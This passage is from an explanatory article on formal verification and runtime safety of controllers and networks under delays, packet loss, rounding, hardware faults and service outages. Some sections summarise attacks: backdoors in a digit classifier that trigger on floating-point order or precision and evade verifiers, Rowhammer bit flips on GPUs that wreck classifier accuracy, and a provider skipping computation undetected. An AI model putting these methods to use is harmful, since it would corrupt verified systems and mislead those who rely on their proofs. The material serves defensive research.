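Their proof first shows that the proposals alone can't always determine the outcome. The three servers must refuse if they all propose "refuse" and approve if they all propose "approve". If the proposals always determined the outcome, then switching them from "refuse" to "approve" one server at a time would flip the outcome when one particular server switched. But if that server crashed before sending anything, the other two would receive the same messages whichever it had proposed, so they would have to make the same decision. At least one starting position is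 therefore open, meaning that crashes and message timing can still lead to either result.

The rest of the proof shows that an open position can stay open. Suppose instead that the arrival of some message always settled the decision. Then at some point this message would lead to "refuse" if it arrived immediately and to "approve" if it arrived just after one other message (or the reverse). If the two messages go to different servers, their order makes no difference, so both orders must lead to the same result. If they go to the same server, that server might stop responding at that moment. The others would have to decide without it, and if it turned out to be only slow, their decision would be wrong for one of the two orders. So delaying the right message each time can keep the servers undecided forever.

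Such bad luck is rare, and protocols that make some choices at random reach a decision with probability 1. But most practical systems rely on partial synchrony, an idea that Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer published in 1988. These systems assume that message delays have a limit, but that the limit is either unknown or applies only after some unknown moment. Protocols designed for these conditions never produce contradictory decisions, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once message delays stay within the limit.

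They achieve this by requiring majorities. With five servers, every decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three have at least one server in common, and the protocol stops that server from helping to approve a refund that an earlier majority refused. If a partition separates three servers from two, the three can continue and the two must wait. The protocol uses clocks only to decide when to give up on an unresponsive server and try another, so a wrong guess costs time but doesn't cause a contradiction. (Servers that send false votes require larger groups.)

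Waiting is harmless for the ledger because recording nothing creates no contradictions, and the customer gets the refund later. But waiting is dangerous for a car, because at 20 m/s it moves 20 m closer to the obstacle if it spends one second carrying out its previous command. The car's safety depends on a message arriving by a deadline, so its designers can't guarantee safety while the network is unreliable and postpone liveness until it stabilizes.

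Some software decisions are more like the car. Suppose the warehouse reports a stolen password, but a partition keeps the message from reaching one of the shop's servers. As long as that server accepts the password, the thief can change orders to "damaged". The server could refuse any password it can't check with the other servers, but then honest employees couldn't work during the partition.

### Braking on old data

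The braking rule allows for data up to 0.1 s old. Suppose network congestion raises the data age to 0.6 s, and the sensor overstates the distance by the permitted 1 m. When the sensor reads 28 m, the obstacle is 27 m away. The car covers another 12 m before the command takes effect, so it starts braking 15 m from the obstacle and hits it at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 15) = 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. This is faster than the 8 m/s impact caused by the 5 m sensor fault considered earlier.

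The network causes only part of the data age. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) divides the total delay into the times taken to observe the situation, choose an action and carry it out, and notes that only their sum matters for the decision. If image processing takes 60 ms and the brakes take 30 ms to respond, the braking proof leaves 10 ms for everything else.

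When delays vary, messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the sensor reports 30 m and then 28 m, but the second reading arrives first. The car starts braking, then receives the older reading of 30 m and releases the brakes. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent* avoids this problem by using each reading only after all earlier ones, but then one late reading delays all the later ones. The braking rule needs only the newest distance, so it can discard any reading older than the one it already has.

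Other controllers need the late readings too. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that the latest observation is often not enough when each observation shows only part of the situation. For example, a controller needs at least two positions to work out how fast a pedestrian is walking. The paper's system therefore uses late observations to update a running estimate of the situation.

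### How much loss an unstable system tolerates

Losses increase the data age. If the sensor sends ten readings a second and they normally arrive without delay, the newest one is at most 0.1 s old. Five losses in a row raise this maximum to 0.6 s. If the network loses 10% of the readings independently, five losses in a row occur about once every three hours of driving.

For the car, each missing reading adds 2 m of uncertainty. In an unstable system, each missing reading multiplies the uncertainty by a constant factor instead. For example, when a robot balances on two wheels, a small lean turns into a larger one unless the motors correct it. Suppose an uncorrected lean grows by a factor a with each time step, and bumps in the floor add random disturbances with variance q. The robot's controller estimates the lean from readings that are exact when they arrive.

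Let P be the expected squared error of the estimate just before a reading is due. With probability λ, the reading arrives and the error drops to zero. With probability 1 − λ, it gets lost and the error stays as it was. On average, the squared error is then (1 − λ)P. During the next step, the error grows by the factor a, which multiplies its square by a², and the bumps add q. So the new value is:

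P' = (1 − λ)a²P + q

Each step multiplies the old P by (1 − λ)a². If this factor is below 1, P settles at q / (1 − (1 − λ)a²); otherwise it grows without limit. The loss rate must therefore stay below 1/a², which is about 44% for a = 1.5 and 25% for a = 2. The table shows the results for a = 2.

| Loss rate | (1 − λ)a² | Expected squared error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | q |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.7q |
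| 20% | 0.8 | 5q |
| 24% | 0.96 | 25q |
| 25% | 1 | Grows by q with each step |
| 30% | 1.2 | Grows by more than 20% with each step |

Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues proved in 2004 that linear systems with several interacting quantities and noisy readings have a threshold too. They analysed the Kalman filter, the standard method for combining noisy readings with a model of the system, and found lower and upper bounds on the share of readings that must arrive. The lower bound is 1 − 1/α², where α is the growth factor of the fastest-growing component. A loss rate above 1/α² is therefore always too high, but in some systems a lower rate is also too high. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) shows that the threshold equals the lower bound for a very general class of linear systems. According to *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013), the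 error is unbounded at the threshold itself, as in the row for 25%.

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold also depends on whether one measures the expected error or the expected squared error. In the robot example, each step multiplies the expected size of the error by (1 − λ)a, so for a = 2 it stays bounded up to a loss rate of 50%. At 30%, the expected error stays bounded but the expected squared error grows forever. Rare, long runs of losses cause the difference, since ten losses in a row multiply the error by 1,024.

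Such gaps are also why a loss rate below the threshold doesn't make the robot safe. It falls over the first time the error gets too large, even if the average error is small. If losses are independent, a long enough gap will eventually occur at any loss rate above zero. In practice, losses tend to come in runs, for example when the robot drives behind a metal shelf. Ten consecutive losses in every 1,000 readings amount to a loss rate of 1%, far below the 25% threshold, but the error grows by a factor of 1,024 during each run.

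### Proofs that allow for delay and loss

A shield is a program that checks every command and replaces those that could lead to a violation of the specification. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for cars that receive data about other road users late, in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). They treated driving as a game against an opponent who always makes the most dangerous move. The shield has a record of where the other car was a few steps ago and which commands its own car has carried out since. It allows a command only if the command is safe for every position the other car could have reached since then.

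The shield was tested in a driving simulator with steps of 0.5 s and a deliberately reckless version of its standard driver. No collisions occurred in the tested scenarios, but the cars braked earlier as the delay grew. Computing the shield for two cars at a junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. In a separate test on a grid, a robot had to collect treasures while avoiding a child, and its average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps. The method needs a known maximum delay and messages that arrive in order.

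Unlike the standard driver in those tests, the driver in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) is a neural network, which controls a car on a highway. The paper proves that a formal model of the car avoids collisions on trips of any length, even if the reaction time and braking force vary. This doesn't prove that the network is safe, but engineers can use the model to verify the network or build a shield around it. Since a lost message just lengthens the reaction time, the proof should also cover losses that keep the delay within the model's limits. The proof applies to a single lane with cars ahead or behind. The paper also reports inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator, and many counterexamples that suggest problems in the training environment.

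Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, verified neural controllers for groups of vehicles, drones and power inverters that receive data from their neighbours up to five time steps late. They trained additional networks to compute an energy-like number for each unit, which is larger when the unit is further from its desired state. The proof requires this number to be below a shrinking limit whenever it isn't much smaller than its recent values for the unit and its neighbours. This condition prevents late data from neighbours from making the deviations keep growing.

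Vehicles in equivalent positions can share one proof, so verifying 50 vehicles took about as long as verifying 10. Three simpler procedures did not finish within five hours for 50 vehicles. In simulations of a platoon with moderate disturbances, the tracking error was 23% lower than with the original controller, but for drones it was only about 0.05% lower.

Zhou and colleagues proved stability, which means that deviations stay within a limit that doesn't depend on the number of vehicles. Vehicles could still collide, because the limit may be larger than the gap between them. The proof assumes that each vehicle measures its own state without delay, and it doesn't model lost messages.

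*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) offers stability certificates that hold however long the delay is. They apply only to positive systems, whose quantities can't become negative if they start at zero or above, and Zhou and colleagues note that many practical systems don't have this property. No such certificate could show that the braking rule prevents collisions, because the car always hits the obstacle if its data is old enough.

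*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) addresses delay and loss together. A remote controller receives measurements two or three steps late and sends commands over a link that loses 1.5–7% of its packets. Each packet contains commands for the current step and the next few. A buffer at the machine applies them in order until a new packet arrives. If they run out first, the buffer repeats the last one.

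The number of commands per packet, h, depends on how likely long gaps are. If each packet is lost with probability p, the chance of losing h packets in a row at least once during T steps is at most (T − h + 2)pʰ. For 200 steps and a loss rate of 3%, this limit is 18% for h = 2 and 0.5% for h = 3. The researchers allowed 1.27%, so they chose h = 3.

The three test systems, including a model of a jet engine compressor, are proven to stay safe with a probability of at least 90–93% over 100–200 steps. In 100,000 simulated runs of each system, at least 99% were safe, so the bounds are conservative. They also weaken as the number of steps grows. For one system, an oscillator, the published numbers give an upper bound of (13.34 + 0.07T)/427.35 on the probability of a violation within T steps, which reaches 100% after about 5,900 steps. At ten steps a second, the bound would guarantee nothing after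 about ten minutes.

The method computes its controllers as polynomials, so these results don't carry over to neural networks. It also assumes independent losses, a constant delay and no lost measurements. The earlier *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, 2025) allowed for losses in both directions, but only for linear systems, and its test case was an electrical circuit.

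### Expiry times, sequence numbers, heartbeats and local control

Engineers can also add simple controls that detect message faults or limit their effects. The table compares the most common ones.

| Control | Handles | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with expiry | Late data and replays of old messages | Loss, repeats before the expiry time, wrong clocks |
| Sequence number | Reordering and duplicates; gaps become visible | A stream that is late as a whole, silence after the last message |
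| Heartbeat | Silence caused by a crash or a partition | The cause of the silence, a frozen sensor with a working transmitter |
| Local control | Faults in the network outside the machine | Delays on board, wrong readings, information available only elsewhere |
| Unique request key | Repeated actions | Requests that never arrive, two keys for one refund |
| Buffered commands | Short gaps | Long gaps, commands based on old readings |

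A timestamp lets the receiver reject old data, but the receiver also needs a rule for what to do when it has no fresh data. Suppose the car brakes whenever its newest reading is more than 0.1 s old. The braking proof then holds no matter how many messages the network loses or delays, because the car keeps driving only if it has a fresh reading of more than 28 m. But with ten readings a second and a loss rate of 10%, the car would brake about once a second.

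If engineers set the expiry time to 0.6 s, the car would brake only after six losses in a row, which happens about once in 31 hours. The threshold must then rise to 25 + 12 + 1 = 38 m, so the car brakes half a second earlier for every obstacle. Sudden braking can also be dangerous in traffic, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* mentions situations in which a vehicle has to swerve instead.

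Expiry times also depend on the clocks. If the sensor's clock is half a second fast, a reading that is 0.6 s old appears to be 0.1 s old, and the car again hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends a separate mechanism that lets a learned controller's command through only if the data is fresh and the action is permissible. According to the survey, excessive delay in perception can invalidate safety guarantees.

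A fixed expiry time is wasteful when the obstacle is far away. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) instead calculates the expiry time from the physical situation. In its example, a car's current control plan remains provably safe for 19 ms, but computing and checking a new plan takes 20 ms. Software that checks only whether the current plan is safe now would wait for the new one and get it 1 ms too late.

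The method converts a safety margin h into a time by dividing h by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. (If that rate α depends on the remaining margin s, the time is the integral of 1/α(s) from the smallest permitted margin up to h.) With exact distances, our braking car has a margin of 10 m when it is 35 m from the obstacle, because it needs 25 m to stop. At 20 m/s, this margin lasts 0.5 s. Suppose a new plan takes up to 0.2 s and the software checks the remaining time every 0.05 s. Under Malik's rules, the software requests a new plan when 0.3 s remain, at 31 m, and switches to a stop mode when 0.05 s remain, at 26 m.

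Malik proves that the car stays safe, but not that it ever gets a new plan in time. If plans keep arriving late, the car stops. Like the ledger, the car can therefore keep safety separate from liveness, provided that stopping is safe and the car switches to stop mode instantly. The calculation also uses the car's current position, so if readings can be up to 0.1 s old, engineers would have to subtract 0.1 s from the remaining time.

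Sequence numbers are simpler because they don't need synchronised clocks. The sender numbers its messages, and the receiver ignores any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This would have prevented the old reading of 30 m from releasing the brakes. But sequence numbers don't reveal a delay that affects every message equally, because messages that all arrive 0.6 s late are still in order. If the sensor restarts and numbers its messages from 1 again, the receiver rejects all its readings. If the receiver restarts and forgets the last number it accepted, it accepts replays.

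A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Without one, a warning system that reports only obstacles is silent both when the road is clear and when the link is dead. The designer has to choose how many heartbeats in a row must go missing before the receiver raises an alarm. With ten heartbeats a second and a loss rate of 10%, a threshold of three causes a false alarm about every two minutes. A threshold of five causes one only about every three hours, but a real failure then goes unnoticed for half a second, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m.

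A missing heartbeat doesn't show that a device has stopped working. If the shop's main server is merely slow and a second server takes over its refunds, both may send the same payment request. The unique key prevents a second payment only if both servers use the same key for a given refund, so they have to store the keys where either can read them.

For machines, the most effective control is often to keep safety decisions off the external network. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work for a robotics company, describe robots that can ask a nearby server for help choosing an action. The final safety check takes 14 ms and always runs on the robot. If the server doesn't answer within 300 ms, the robot uses its own fallback, which happened in 0.4% of these decisions. At one such decision a second, that would be about once every four minutes.

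The fallback begins with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for all the robot's normal operating conditions. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often robots use the fallback, alongside the number of collisions, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. Under local control, the robot also makes its final decision using only what its own sensors can detect. A roadside camera may detect a cyclist behind a parked lorry before the car does, and the car can use that warning as long as it doesn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear.

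## Arithmetic, hardware and service failures

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴ in single precision gets 0, because the sum is rounded back to 2²⁴. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it gets 1.

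The order of the terms matters too. Even in single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1, because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. A neuron may add thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks, splits such a sum among many small cores, so the order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the GPU processes at once.

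### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-valued network, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a particular computer runs it. Many verifiers use floating-point numbers but are still theoretically sound, because they round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between the bounds. But the deployed network's result may lie outside those bounds if its computer adds the same numbers in a different order or with a different precision.

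To demonstrate this, the researchers hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each backdoor adds up constants such as 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and makes the network give wrong answers if the result shows that the sum was computed in a certain precision or order. The network labels 98.11% of test images correctly while the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% while it is active. One backdoor was active when a GPU processed images one at a time and inactive when the same GPU, running the same library, processed ten at once.

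They then ran eight verification tools, in ten set-ups, on these networks and 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images.

| Backdoor reacts to | Computing environments that activated it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
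| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ (or 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ in double precision). Added from left to right, the sum is 512. If the large positive number comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the sum is 0. None of the eight environments used such an order, so this row shows a gap in the tools more than a practical danger. The precision backdoor is more worrying, because nine of the ten set-ups calculated in double precision, while neural networks usually run in single precision or less.

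The attack requires tampering with the network's weights, so it matters most to a company that verifies a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. Rounding can also invalidate results about networks that nobody has altered. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a network mislabelled even though a verifier had certified the region around them. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

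One remedy is to fix the order of execution. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed with intervals are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed computer. Engineers then have to keep the chip, the library and the number of inputs per batch constant, and verify again whenever one changes. That is realistic for a car's controller, which handles one input at a time on one kind of chip, but much harder for a cloud service, where the batch size changes with the number of customers.

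Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a small unit such as 1/65,536, so the computer can add them as whole numbers and get the same sum in any order, as long as no result exceeds the permitted range. Multiplication still rounds, but the rounding error has a known maximum. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practical soundness, although a network may lose some accuracy when engineers convert it to fixed-point arithmetic.

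Many decisions need neither remedy. If the refund check counts in cents, the comparison "at most 20,000" is exact. The braking rule compares a reading with 28 m. Single-precision numbers near 28 are about two millionths of a metre apart, so the rounding error is negligible next to a sensor error of 1 m.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

The remaining question is how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examines a fast method that computes a constant L, the most that the gap between two labels' scores can change per unit of change in the image. Suppose "stop sign" scores 2 points more than any other label and L is 5. No change smaller than 0.4 can then alter the label. In general, a label is safe against changes of size ε if

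gap > L × ε

Murray tested a certifier that performs this check with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumes the network computes with real numbers. For each of three image classifiers, he found certified images that the single-precision network labelled differently after a permitted change. But these changes measured between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. For changes of the usual sizes, 0.14 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

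He then changed the digit classifier by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. On a computer, rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. After similar changes to classifiers of clothing images and of colour photographs, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, respectively, were false.

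Murray's method adds an allowance for the largest rounding error in the permitted range of images, much as the braking threshold includes 1 m for the sensor. The method rejected every certificate that he had refuted and took only milliseconds per image. Few certificates were lost to the allowance on most models. More were lost on the colour photographs, but measurements from a double-precision run recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The theory also excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid, so it doesn't cover every network in use.

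Rounding is therefore a small risk for a network that a company trained itself, and an allowance like Murray's removes most of that risk with little downside.

### Wrong results from faulty chips

These remedies still assume that the chip performs each operation correctly. A computer that stores the braking threshold in single precision represents 28 m as 1.75 × 2⁴. If the lowest bit of the exponent flips, the threshold becomes 1.75 × 2³ = 14 m. In the worst case the braking proof allows, with the sensor 1 m off and data 0.1 s old, the car starts braking 11 m from the obstacle and hits it at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 11) = 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The table shows what other single-bit flips would do in the same situation.

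| Flipped bit | Threshold becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest digit | 28.000002 m | The car stops in time |
| Highest stored digit after the point | 20 m | Impact at 11 m/s |
| Lowest exponent bit | 14 m | Impact at 15 m/s |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 448 m | The car brakes for anything within 448 m |
| Highest exponent bit | Almost 0 | Impact at 20 m/s, without braking |

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The best figures come from companies that train language models on thousands of GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six cases made up 1.4% of its unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

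Six events on 16,000 GPUs in 54 days is a rate of about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one in 400 years for a single GPU. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only corruption that stopped the training and that its engineers traced to the hardware. At the measured rate, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have about one event every three and a half days, though a car's computer may fail more or less often than a GPU in a data centre.

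*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that a local fault can disturb the whole process. Corruption during training doesn't undermine a later proof, because a verifier analyses the finished weights. A proof is vulnerable to corruption after verification, either in the stored weights or in the running network's calculations.

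Testing chips before use misses many defective ones. *SDCs in the Wild*, by researchers at ByteDance, examines 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices, because many faults appear only with particular data in one part of the chip. Other faults develop as the chip ages, so a GPU that passed every test when new can still become unreliable.

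### Error-correcting memory, checksums and the A320 recall

Radiation can flip bits even in a working chip. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive about the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. EASA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, put more load on the aircraft's structure than it can withstand.

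The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft. Airlines had to modify or replace the computers before flying passengers again, and for most aircraft, reinstalling an earlier version of the software was enough. EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", so the directive doesn't establish the cause of the JetBlue incident. Still, if an older program makes the same hardware acceptable, how software handles corrupted values must matter a great deal. A proof about the aircraft's control laws would not have revealed this weakness if it relied on the assumption that memory keeps its contents.

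Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in each block and detects two, so it would have restored the threshold from 14 m to 28 m before the program read it. But it protects only data in memory. The defective GPUs at ByteDance had error-correcting memory and still produced wrong results, because the errors came from the parts that calculate.

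A checksum is a number that a program computes from its data and stores for comparison. If the braking computer recalculates the checksum of its constants every 0.1 s, it can detect a changed threshold before the car travels more than about 2 m, and reload the correct value. This works for thresholds and network weights because they never change while the car is driving, but it doesn't show whether a newly calculated value is correct.

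The most direct way to check a calculation is to repeat it. Some of the systems surveyed in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) do this, but it roughly doubles the work, and a defective chip may make the same mistake twice. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues argue that existing detectors for large training runs are either too slow or too inaccurate. They propose a detector with two stages, a sensor and a verifier, that works while training continues.

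### Bits that an attacker flips

Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. A program that reads certain rows hundreds of thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second can drain enough charge from a neighbouring row to flip some of its bits. This attack, known as Rowhammer, can change data that the attacker's program has no permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. The attack flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks it targeted. In the half-precision format of the weights, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. One such flip reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%.

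NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence, and it stopped the early attacks because they rarely flipped two bits in the same block. That changed with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), whose attack concentrates its reads on the rows next to the target and avoids the chip's built-in countermeasures. With error correction off, it flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in the first attack. In 387 cases, two flips fell in the same 16-byte block, which error correction can detect but not repair. In two cases, three did, which it can miss or change to another wrong value.

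With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and restarting a cloud GPU can take up to 20 minutes. The researchers also gained control of the whole machine. The GPU keeps running for about 10 ms after it detects a double error, which is long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. Anyone who controls the machine could replace the refund rule, and a proof about the original rule would not apply to the new one.

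The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. That is possible when cloud customers share one, but unlikely in a car. The attack targets a type of memory common in workstations. These experiments didn't test the type used in the largest data-centre GPUs. A company that verifies its decision logic should probably run it on hardware it doesn't share, since error correction alone no longer prevents these attacks.

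### A kernel verified together with its machine

A proof can cover some hardware behaviour that would otherwise have to be assumed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than the microkernel seL4. The hardware model includes eight processor cores with shared memory, a disk controller that writes to memory by itself, and serial ports for the console. Interrupts can arrive and power can fail at any moment, and power can return later.

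Their main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages, such as one saying that it has run out of memory. If the user saves a word in a file and the power goes off and on again, a command that prints the file must still show the word or report an error. The theorem covers the few programs that the researchers also verified, but even an unverified program can't corrupt the kernel's memory.

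The proof is about the compiled bytes, so the trusted computing base includes the machine model and the proof checker but not the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the processor part of the model, even though it comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days, compared with years for seL4.

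The theorem is a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to check that it does print. They have not yet proved any liveness property, or that one process can't learn another's secrets.

The proof also doesn't cover bit flips. Its model assumes that reading from memory returns a value that a core or a device has written there. Engineers could add random flips to the model, but no useful theorem would be true if any number of bits could change at any time, because the kernel's own instructions could turn into a different program. They would have to limit the flips, for example to one per block between corrections. Engineers could then prove that error-correcting memory removes them, and the remaining assumption would be a flip rate that they can measure. The Rowhammer results show that an attacker can exceed such a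 limit.

### When a service doesn't answer

A verified program on working hardware may still depend on computers that its owner doesn't control. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at AWS disrupted websites and apps around the world. According to AWS, the failure began in its Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into network addresses. One AWS program regularly produces plans for which addresses to list, and three independent copies of another program apply those plans. Before a copy applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the current one. That night, one copy passed this check and then slowed down badly. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting obsolete ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other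 copy's clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the automatic system couldn't repair it.

The failed assumption was that the newest plan at the time of the program's check would still be the newest when the program applied it. By then the check was out of date, like the distance readings in the braking example. A model checker can find such an error in a small model with two copies of the program, if the model lets a copy pause between checking and acting. Amazon's engineers had used model checking on DynamoDB's replication protocol more than ten years earlier, but a result about replication doesn't cover the directory that directs customers to the database.

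DynamoDB was back within about three hours, but other services took until the afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to renew all the connections at once. It had so many to renew that connections expired before it could finish, and it had to start again. Engineers ended this cycle by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

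If the shop's refund check had used a database in that region, it could safely have refused refunds until queries succeeded again. But a program that treats a failed query for earlier refunds as an empty result may pay the same refund twice.

The Waymo cars in San Francisco stalled for a different reason, a backlog of requests to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars stood still while they waited for delayed answers, which added to the congestion.

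The assumption that failed here was that a person would answer promptly. That is reasonable when requests come from unrelated problems in different places, but a power cut causes many at once. Suppose 20 employees can each answer one request a minute, and together they normally receive 15 a minute. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait an hour.

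A load limit prevents such a queue by rejecting requests that nobody can answer in time. This is better than accepting them all, because late answers are wasted work. A load limit protected AWS's recovery, where most requests could wait. A car in the middle of a junction can't try again later, so it needs something safe to do on its own after a rejection. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which reduces the number of requests. Engineers should test such systems at the load they expect during a disaster, which is hard to estimate from the average load.

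### Proving which model replied

A service that does answer may not be running the program its customer approved. A provider could replace an expensive language model with a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the reply. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype lets a customer check for both. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. To check the proof, the customer needs the fingerprint, the request and the reply, but not the weights.

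Help Net Security reports that producing the proofs adds an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with processing the same text in the usual way. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. That delay may be acceptable for a disputed refund, but it is too long for a car that needs to brake. Preparing the model takes another 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

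According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It proves results for an integer version of the model that doesn't choose words at random, so there is again a gap between the theoretical network and the deployed one. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's preferred token at every position, although nobody had swapped the model. FlashProve can tolerate some deviations, but the proof then no longer establishes how the text was generated. The customer also has to get the fingerprint from someone other than the provider.

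*Sable* (2026) describes a concurrent system that proves inference bit for bit. It suits models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights of a secret model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to verify the floating-point calculation that the provider actually ran. The provider records intermediate results, and the proof checks a random sample of them, allowing each operation its normal rounding error. In tests on five models, no honest calculation failed the check. But at the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation without getting caught. With that limit lowered to a tenth, the proofs take 6.6 times the resources. It is too early to rely on these results because the paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and its complete proofs so far cover small models.

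Song explicitly excludes whether information the model receives from outside tools is true, and FlashProve doesn't check it either. If a thief changes an order's entry to "damaged", the proof confirms only that the approved model recommended the refund. An investigator can then rule out a swapped model and examine the order record.

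## Runtime monitoring and switching to a backup

Sensors drift, networks slow down and roads get wet after engineers have finished a proof. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a stated condition while the system operates, can detect some of these changes and hand control to a simpler backup controller, which is usually verified. In the braking car, for example, the monitor could compare the readings of two distance sensors, and the backup could apply the brakes if they disagree.

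### What an alarm means

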